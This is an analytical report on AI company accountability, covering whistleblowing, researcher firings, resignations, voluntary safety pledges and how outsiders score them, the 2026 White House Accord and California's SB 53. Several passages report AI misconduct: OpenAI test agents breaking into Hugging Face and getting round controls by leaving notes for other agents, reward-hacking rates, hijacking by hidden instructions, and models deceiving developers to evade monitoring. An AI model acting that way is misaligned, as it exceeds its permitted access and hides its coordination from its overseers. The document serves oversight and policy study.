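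OpenAI never used the power, but this is a weak defence because such a threat deters criticism even if nobody carries it out, and nobody can count the criticisms that former employees withheld.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to the authorities. They said the agreements required staff, for instance, to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Even when staff do report to an authority, officials may have no power to act if the company is doing something dangerous but legal, although since January 2026 California has protected some staff who report catastrophic risks.

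### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes the letter's complaint that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

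1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
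4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had largely met it for former staff by withdrawing the exit terms. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses. That October, in version 2.0 of its scaling policy, it promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising a safety concern or revealing that the clause existed.

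OpenAI and Anthropic have partly met the letter's second request. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its scaling policy. But these channels lead to people inside the company. The letter asked for a channel that also reaches an independent body, and for anonymity that employees can verify rather than take on trust.

No frontier developer has publicly accepted all four principles. The last is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed and then publish secrets that rivals could use. A company could limit that risk by letting an independent body make the decision, which is one reason the second principle matters.

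In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and states that staff may go to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute assessed seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check a published policy for gaps and employees can cite it, but publication doesn't show how managers treat the people who use it.

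### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had pressed the company to be more careful. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what an agent is planning. In the summer, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Balesni helped draft a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning, and took it to colleagues, a senior executive and a board member. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and argued that METR needed more access than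 it was getting.

On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of Astra, and OpenAI began to look for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the report on the break-in, of the leak, and some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with him. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

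Each researcher describes a different reason for being fired. Korbak says managers told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

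OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's public statement in full. The statement mentions a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but does not describe it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

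OpenAI may have found a real breach. A company whose designs are worth billions has to investigate leaks, and disappearing messages on an unapproved app make that harder, even if Korbak is right that many people in Silicon Valley consider them good security practice. But the same statement says OpenAI will be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and Wang says she made one. A company spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the actual problem unclear. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, so neither they nor the public can test the accusation.

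The way OpenAI handled the dismissals can discourage other staff even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong will also avoid things that are allowed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He wants clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Anthropic has such a rule in its arrangement with METR, telling employees to share information except in listed categories such as the design of its models.

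The researchers' advocacy had some effect. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three published, including keeping models monitorable. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the firings to break with METR, but it later signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators.

OpenAI has fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

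The House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information, and to say what the three had shared and with whom. They wanted answers by 13 November. An independent investigator who could read the chats and OpenAI's findings could settle most of the dispute without publishing trade secrets.

### Jacob Coxon and the resignations of 2026

Several employees left Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and publicly explained why. In February, a safety researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that "the world is in peril" and saying he would turn to poetry. That same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October and argued in The Atlantic that AI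 companies should operate like nuclear plants.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, drew more attention than any of the others. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

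In posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much danger civilisation was in, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called it arrogant for a private company to commit the world to such a gamble. But he told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

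Evan Hubinger confirmed the fear the next day and gave his own estimate of more than 10%, but he disagreed with at least part of the verdict. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best", though it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Even if the two men agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about whether doing one's best in a race makes it responsible to take part.

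Nobody has confirmed Coxon's charge about OpenAI's staff, and some evidence counts against it. While he worked there, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. But the views of a few outspoken researchers don't show what most of their colleagues think.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. Four days later, its chief executive published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. In it, the chief executive agreed with Coxon that one company could not solve the problem alone, but did not accept that Anthropic should stop.

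Coxon had been a junior employee, and his posts told specialists little they hadn't heard before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says the new part was that important people still at the company publicly endorsed such a warning. The timing also helped, because METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in were less than two weeks old. Axios counted 142 million views on X. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his campaign for a legal "kill switch" for AI. Coxon wasn't responsible for all of the public attention, which rose further when the chief executives joined in (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

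He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he lost it, but he still had shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford in November why he kept them, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money." thezvi's *AI #195* notes that by 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity. Keeping the shares would not have made his warning false. If anything, he was speaking against his financial interest, since regulation could make them worth less.

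### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also speak publicly as a group, with their employers' approval. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of the whole field. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

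The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,386 by the autumn. Wang, who coined this use of the word "pacing" according to the three researchers' letter, guessed that the signatories were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would mean those companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

Some of the signatories help set the current pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists four Anthropic co-founders besides Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter. Some people signed despite strong doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and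 might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. The letter was easy to endorse because it gave the work to the government and any resulting limit would apply to rivals too. It also matched what both companies had said about the weakness of acting alone, and OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only a week before. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi attributes the broad support to the letter's careful wording, which separates preparing to slow down from slowing down and does not spell out the worst dangers.

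The letter gave the chief executives terms to use, and by mid-September Altman and Amodei were both calling for pacing. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late November on how its models' perplexity had improved in pre-training and proposed them as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. Such a measure would help regulators see whether progress was speeding up, but it would miss abilities that a model gains after pre-training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to use tools and work through long tasks. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

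### Why worried employees stay

Money is one reason employees stay or keep quiet when they think their company is wrong. Equity usually vests in instalments over several years, so an employee who leaves nearly always forfeits some of it. The forfeited amount grows with the company's value, so leaving costs more as the technology becomes more powerful. Vested shares can also affect what employees say, because a public warning might lower the share price.

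But pay can't explain everyone's choice. Coxon left two months early, and people with these skills could earn a lot elsewhere. Many accept the replaceability argument and hope to make the technology safer from inside. They may also like the freedom they have. Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. OpenAI later dismissed him, and thezvi then quoted the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

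Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back. Doing safety research would have meant changing roles, since he had worked on making models more capable. By leaving, he at least stopped doing work he considered dangerous. A safety researcher who resigns has no such benefit to offset the lost influence.

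### Who is left after a resignation

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. Suppose 30 members of a 100-person team think the company is reckless, and 15 of them resign. If their replacements are on average as worried as the original team was, only about 20 of the 100 will now think the company is reckless. The number will probably be lower, because anyone who read the resignation letters and applied anyway is likely to be less worried.

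OpenAI's record fits this argument without proving it. Jan Leike was one of several safety leaders who left in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also given up the post by April 2025, and that the company then spread the team's work across several groups. Turnover was high, but neither Madry nor Candela is known to have moved in protest, and nobody has shown that the people who took over worried less.

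People who leave can also keep some influence. Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at a third company, Thinking Machines. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI years ago, now sits on the board of the foundation that controls it. Former staff can speak more freely too, unless the company has made their equity conditional on their silence.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from staff, including public resignations, have achieved a surprising amount for the effort involved. He thinks companies give way partly because many people in them want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that their employees will see them as the villains and leave. If so, managers can safely ignore a worried employee who would never resign, and employees can no longer use the threat of resigning once they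 have left.

A threat to quit is much stronger when many people make it together, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated. Coxon urged researchers who stay at the companies to demand different conditions now. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't go that far, since it doesn't commit its signatories to any action if their own employers refuse to slow down.

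## Pledges made to governments, and how outsiders score them

Governments have obtained promises from many AI companies at once. The White House secured eight commitments in 2023, a summit in Seoul produced another set in 2024, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. All three sets are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Academics, campaigners and journalists have therefore done most of the checking, relying largely on what the companies publish.

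### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and independent experts;
2. share information about dangers with each other and with governments;
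3. protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about the technology.

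The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

The July version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It therefore didn't cover a new model slightly weaker than a rival's, however dangerous that model was. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, which fixed this for the later signatories. But neither version specified how much testing was enough. "Protecting children", part of the seventh commitment, could mean blocking images of abuse or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do one while ignoring the other.

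### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. This group was more international and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China.

Each company promised to assess its models' risks before deploying them, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it planned to stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase the danger or reveal too much commercial information. Each had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

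The promise not to deploy is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds. A company can keep the promise without ever withholding a model if it sets them too high for any model to reach. The deadline was easier to check, and it had an effect. Most signatories had no framework when they signed, and by late 2025 twelve companies had published one.

In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, some signatories still had not published a full framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they had not broken the pledge because neither had signed it in Seoul.

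### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments is against Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Google published a six-page card with little detail on safety tests on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

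That August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul pledge and setting "a dangerous precedent". PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. In April, a Google executive had said that the March release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so both cards were early by Google's own rule.

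In Seoul, Google promised to be open about how it manages risk, but it did not promise a report with every release. Its White House commitment does cover reports for "all new significant model public releases". But that commitment has no deadline either, so the wording gives no basis for concluding that a 22-day delay breaks it while a two-day delay doesn't.

Google's "experimental" label is still a poor excuse, because the danger depends on what a model can do and how many people can use it. If the label were enough, a company could avoid ever reporting on a model by continuing to call it experimental. The missing information also mattered, since Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google defeated the purpose of its promise for several weeks, though the promise was worded too loosely to prove a breach. A deadline,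 such as the first day of public access, would have settled the dispute.

### Three attempts to keep score

Scoring studies try to judge many companies by the same standard instead of focusing on one release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept the 2023 commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the kind of document that companies had promised in Seoul. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition, covers companies' safety practices more generally.

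| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | The text of safety frameworks | Safety practices in six areas |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Seven reviewers grade the evidence on 37 indicators |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
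| Middle | Average 52% | Median 18% | Z.ai, D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The percentages in the first two columns can't be compared because the studies used different methods. Cohere scored 43% for keeping its White House commitments in a study that looked for signs of activity, and 8% for its framework in one that compared the policy with the standards of much older industries.

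In the White House study, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The body of the longer version gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't change the general finding. The averages differ only because the detailed score sheet gives Palantir all three points for weight security, while the summary lists it among the eleven companies with none.

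Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They checked how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who makes the decisions. They acknowledge that low scores were likely because AI risk management is so new. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best-scoring practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For example, if one company scored 80% for security and 0% for audits, and another did the reverse, each would average 40%, but a third company that copied both strengths would score 80%.

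The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices came to 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Other industries have used auditors and risk officers for decades, so a lack of known methods does not excuse the low scores. For analysing and evaluating risk, the combined best practices reached only 39%, which suggests that the methods are still immature.

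All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that does not clearly define its threshold.

The Future of Life Institute collects documents and survey answers, then asks its reviewers to grade each company in each area. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averages their grades. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, an area where no company scored higher. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions.

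OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. A company's grade for testing its models is evidently a poor guide to whether it can contain them during testing.

### One indicator from evidence to score

In the third White House commitment, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", a system for noticing when an employee may be about to steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues made this one of their 30 indicators and gave a company the point if it published evidence that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

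The team began with each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts. They then used a search tool to look for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might match the indicator, and read the pages it found. They accepted only material the company had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. Two members, working separately, scored every company and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. When the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case.

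Anthropic got the point because its scaling policy mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored zero because the search found no evidence. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no proof that it was doing so. IBM and Nvidia both sell related services to clients, but neither clearly disclosed that it protected its own models this way, so they also scored zero.

This point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total and a third of its score for weight security. A company earns it whether or not the programme works. Under this rule, Anthropic would have kept its point even after narrowing its security standard's coverage of insiders in May 2025.

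### What disclosure can and cannot show

A company that screens staff carefully and logs every access to its weights would score zero for security if it told nobody, while another could get full marks by publishing a page about a programme it barely runs.

This effect could be large. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the study's 30 indicators. A company that fully kept all eight commitments but published only what the sixth requires would score 23%, or 30% with the two points for reward programmes, which have to be public to attract anyone. Apple scored only 13%. Discretion about its security can't explain that whole score, because it earned just one of the seven points for public reporting. However, Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

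Scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or images received all four points for watermarking by default. Cohere is one of them, and without those four indicators its score falls from 43% to 35%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. But members received two points for sharing information just for belonging, which accounts for nearly seven of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

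A company could earn a point for a pledge while also acting against it. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though it uses encryption that prevents anyone from detecting abuse in private messages. It would have kept the point despite its internal rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, because the public learned of those rules from a leak. OpenAI earned a point for advancing safety research in the same year it disbanded its Superalignment team.

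The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of their 480 decisions, or 76%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 80% differ by a single indicator, so the gap means little.

Stelling and colleagues' method has a different weakness. They graded written commitments, which may not reflect what a company does. A company could reach 54% by copying its rivals' best paragraphs without changing its conduct.

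The Future of Life Institute surveys companies to fill gaps in the public record. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. This may be because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it, but answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, finished only 0.01 points behind Z.ai on a scale where an A is worth 4, so a slightly different choice of indicators could have reversed their order.

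There is still a good case for scoring disclosure, because outsiders can't see inside the companies and companies can raise their scores by publishing more. Security is a fair reason to withhold some details, but at least one company disclosed enough to earn each of the three points on protecting weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Anthropic has also published a page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, which makes its claims much easier to check. The most reasonable reading of a zero is that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

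Outsiders now have less information for judging AI companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities, who acknowledge that it measures disclosure, not quality. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14.

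### Who keeps score, and what companies reply

Wang and her co-authors were at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. A Stanford fellowship funded one of them, Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Another, Kevin Klyman, later went to work in government. The team published a justification for every score, so a company can dispute a particular decision.

SaferAI's benchmark comes largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the 2025 assessment. A company that rejects Campos's approach to managing risk will reject the scores too, though this overlap doesn't make the benchmark wrong. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 decisions.

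The Future of Life Institute has the most obvious stake, since it campaigns for limits on AI. Its largest known gift was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum. Elon Musk was an early donor, and his company xAI still received an F. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven broadly agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered an average.

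In July 2025, after the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI had published earlier ratings, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that these did not take into account all of its safety efforts. That is probably true, but the company decides how much of that work outsiders can see. Other companies have simply declared that they kept their promises. Meta said that by publishing material about its models, it had shared information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim, since the commitment would mean little if ordinary publication were enough. They also gave Salesforce no credit for a reward programme that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

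### Testing the models themselves

Outsiders can also test the products instead of relying on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded about 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A single company-wide grade would hide the difference between Google's results on these two tests.

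Gray Swan has ties to companies whose models it tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and OpenAI's model came first on reward hacking. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's models did badly. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Other laboratories can repeat tests on a released model, so favouritism would be easier to expose than in a panel's grades. But testing a finished product cannot show whether its developer watches for insider threats, keeps its agents contained during training or has a board that would stop a release.

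### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump called it morally binding, but it created no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

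The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length.

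The promise about hacking is unusually firm, so if a model breaks into another company's systems again, its developer will find it hard to argue that it kept its word. The outside auditor and the board committee would supply some of the independent oversight that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. But the four layers include no thresholds, no promise to withhold a dangerous model and no duty to publish anything, which makes the Accord weaker than the Seoul commitments in those respects. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, showing what they had done to keep it. Without such a report, outsiders scoring the Accord would have even less evidence than they had for the promises of 2023.

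Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government will not appoint a common one and that the accord prescribes no single method of testing. Two companies could both report passing an audit even if one's auditor spent a month with the training systems and the other's only read some policies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. That is the right question, even though her firm sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about who may perform them.

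The White House added deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and must announce a process for putting the controls in place by the same day. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February.

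OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, so they will have to do little to meet these deadlines. The deadlines could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has named an auditor, but the auditor's findings will remain private unless the company chooses to publish them or a law requires it to. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

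## Laws that hold companies to their published safety plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, months before the White House Accord. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which had been voluntary. A company that breaks its own plan can now be fined, whereas before it mostly risked criticism.

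### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With 30,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training would reach that total in about 39 days. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

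A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it handles dangers from models that only its own staff use. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

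The law specifies which topics a safety plan must cover, but the company decides where to set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

| What a large developer must disclose | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification | Everyone |
| Report on a new model's risks and tests | On or before release | Everyone |
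| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| Incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The rule in the second row settles the kind of dispute Google had over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report is due when a company makes a model available to third parties, other than those whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a model "experimental" while anyone can use it for free would probably not postpone the deadline.

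Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

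The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so they would not include the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did get round its controls, during a test of hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could disagree about whether leaving notes for other agents on a package service was deceptive.

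If the break-in did qualify, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident. It was 12 July if discovery came on 27 June, when staff recognised the message board, or 4 August if it came on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals.

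### Protection for staff, and fines for companies

SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, probably would not have qualified, though California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

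The employee has to report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for communicating with METR, as he says managers told him, he would need to show that he had also raised a qualifying danger with someone on the list.

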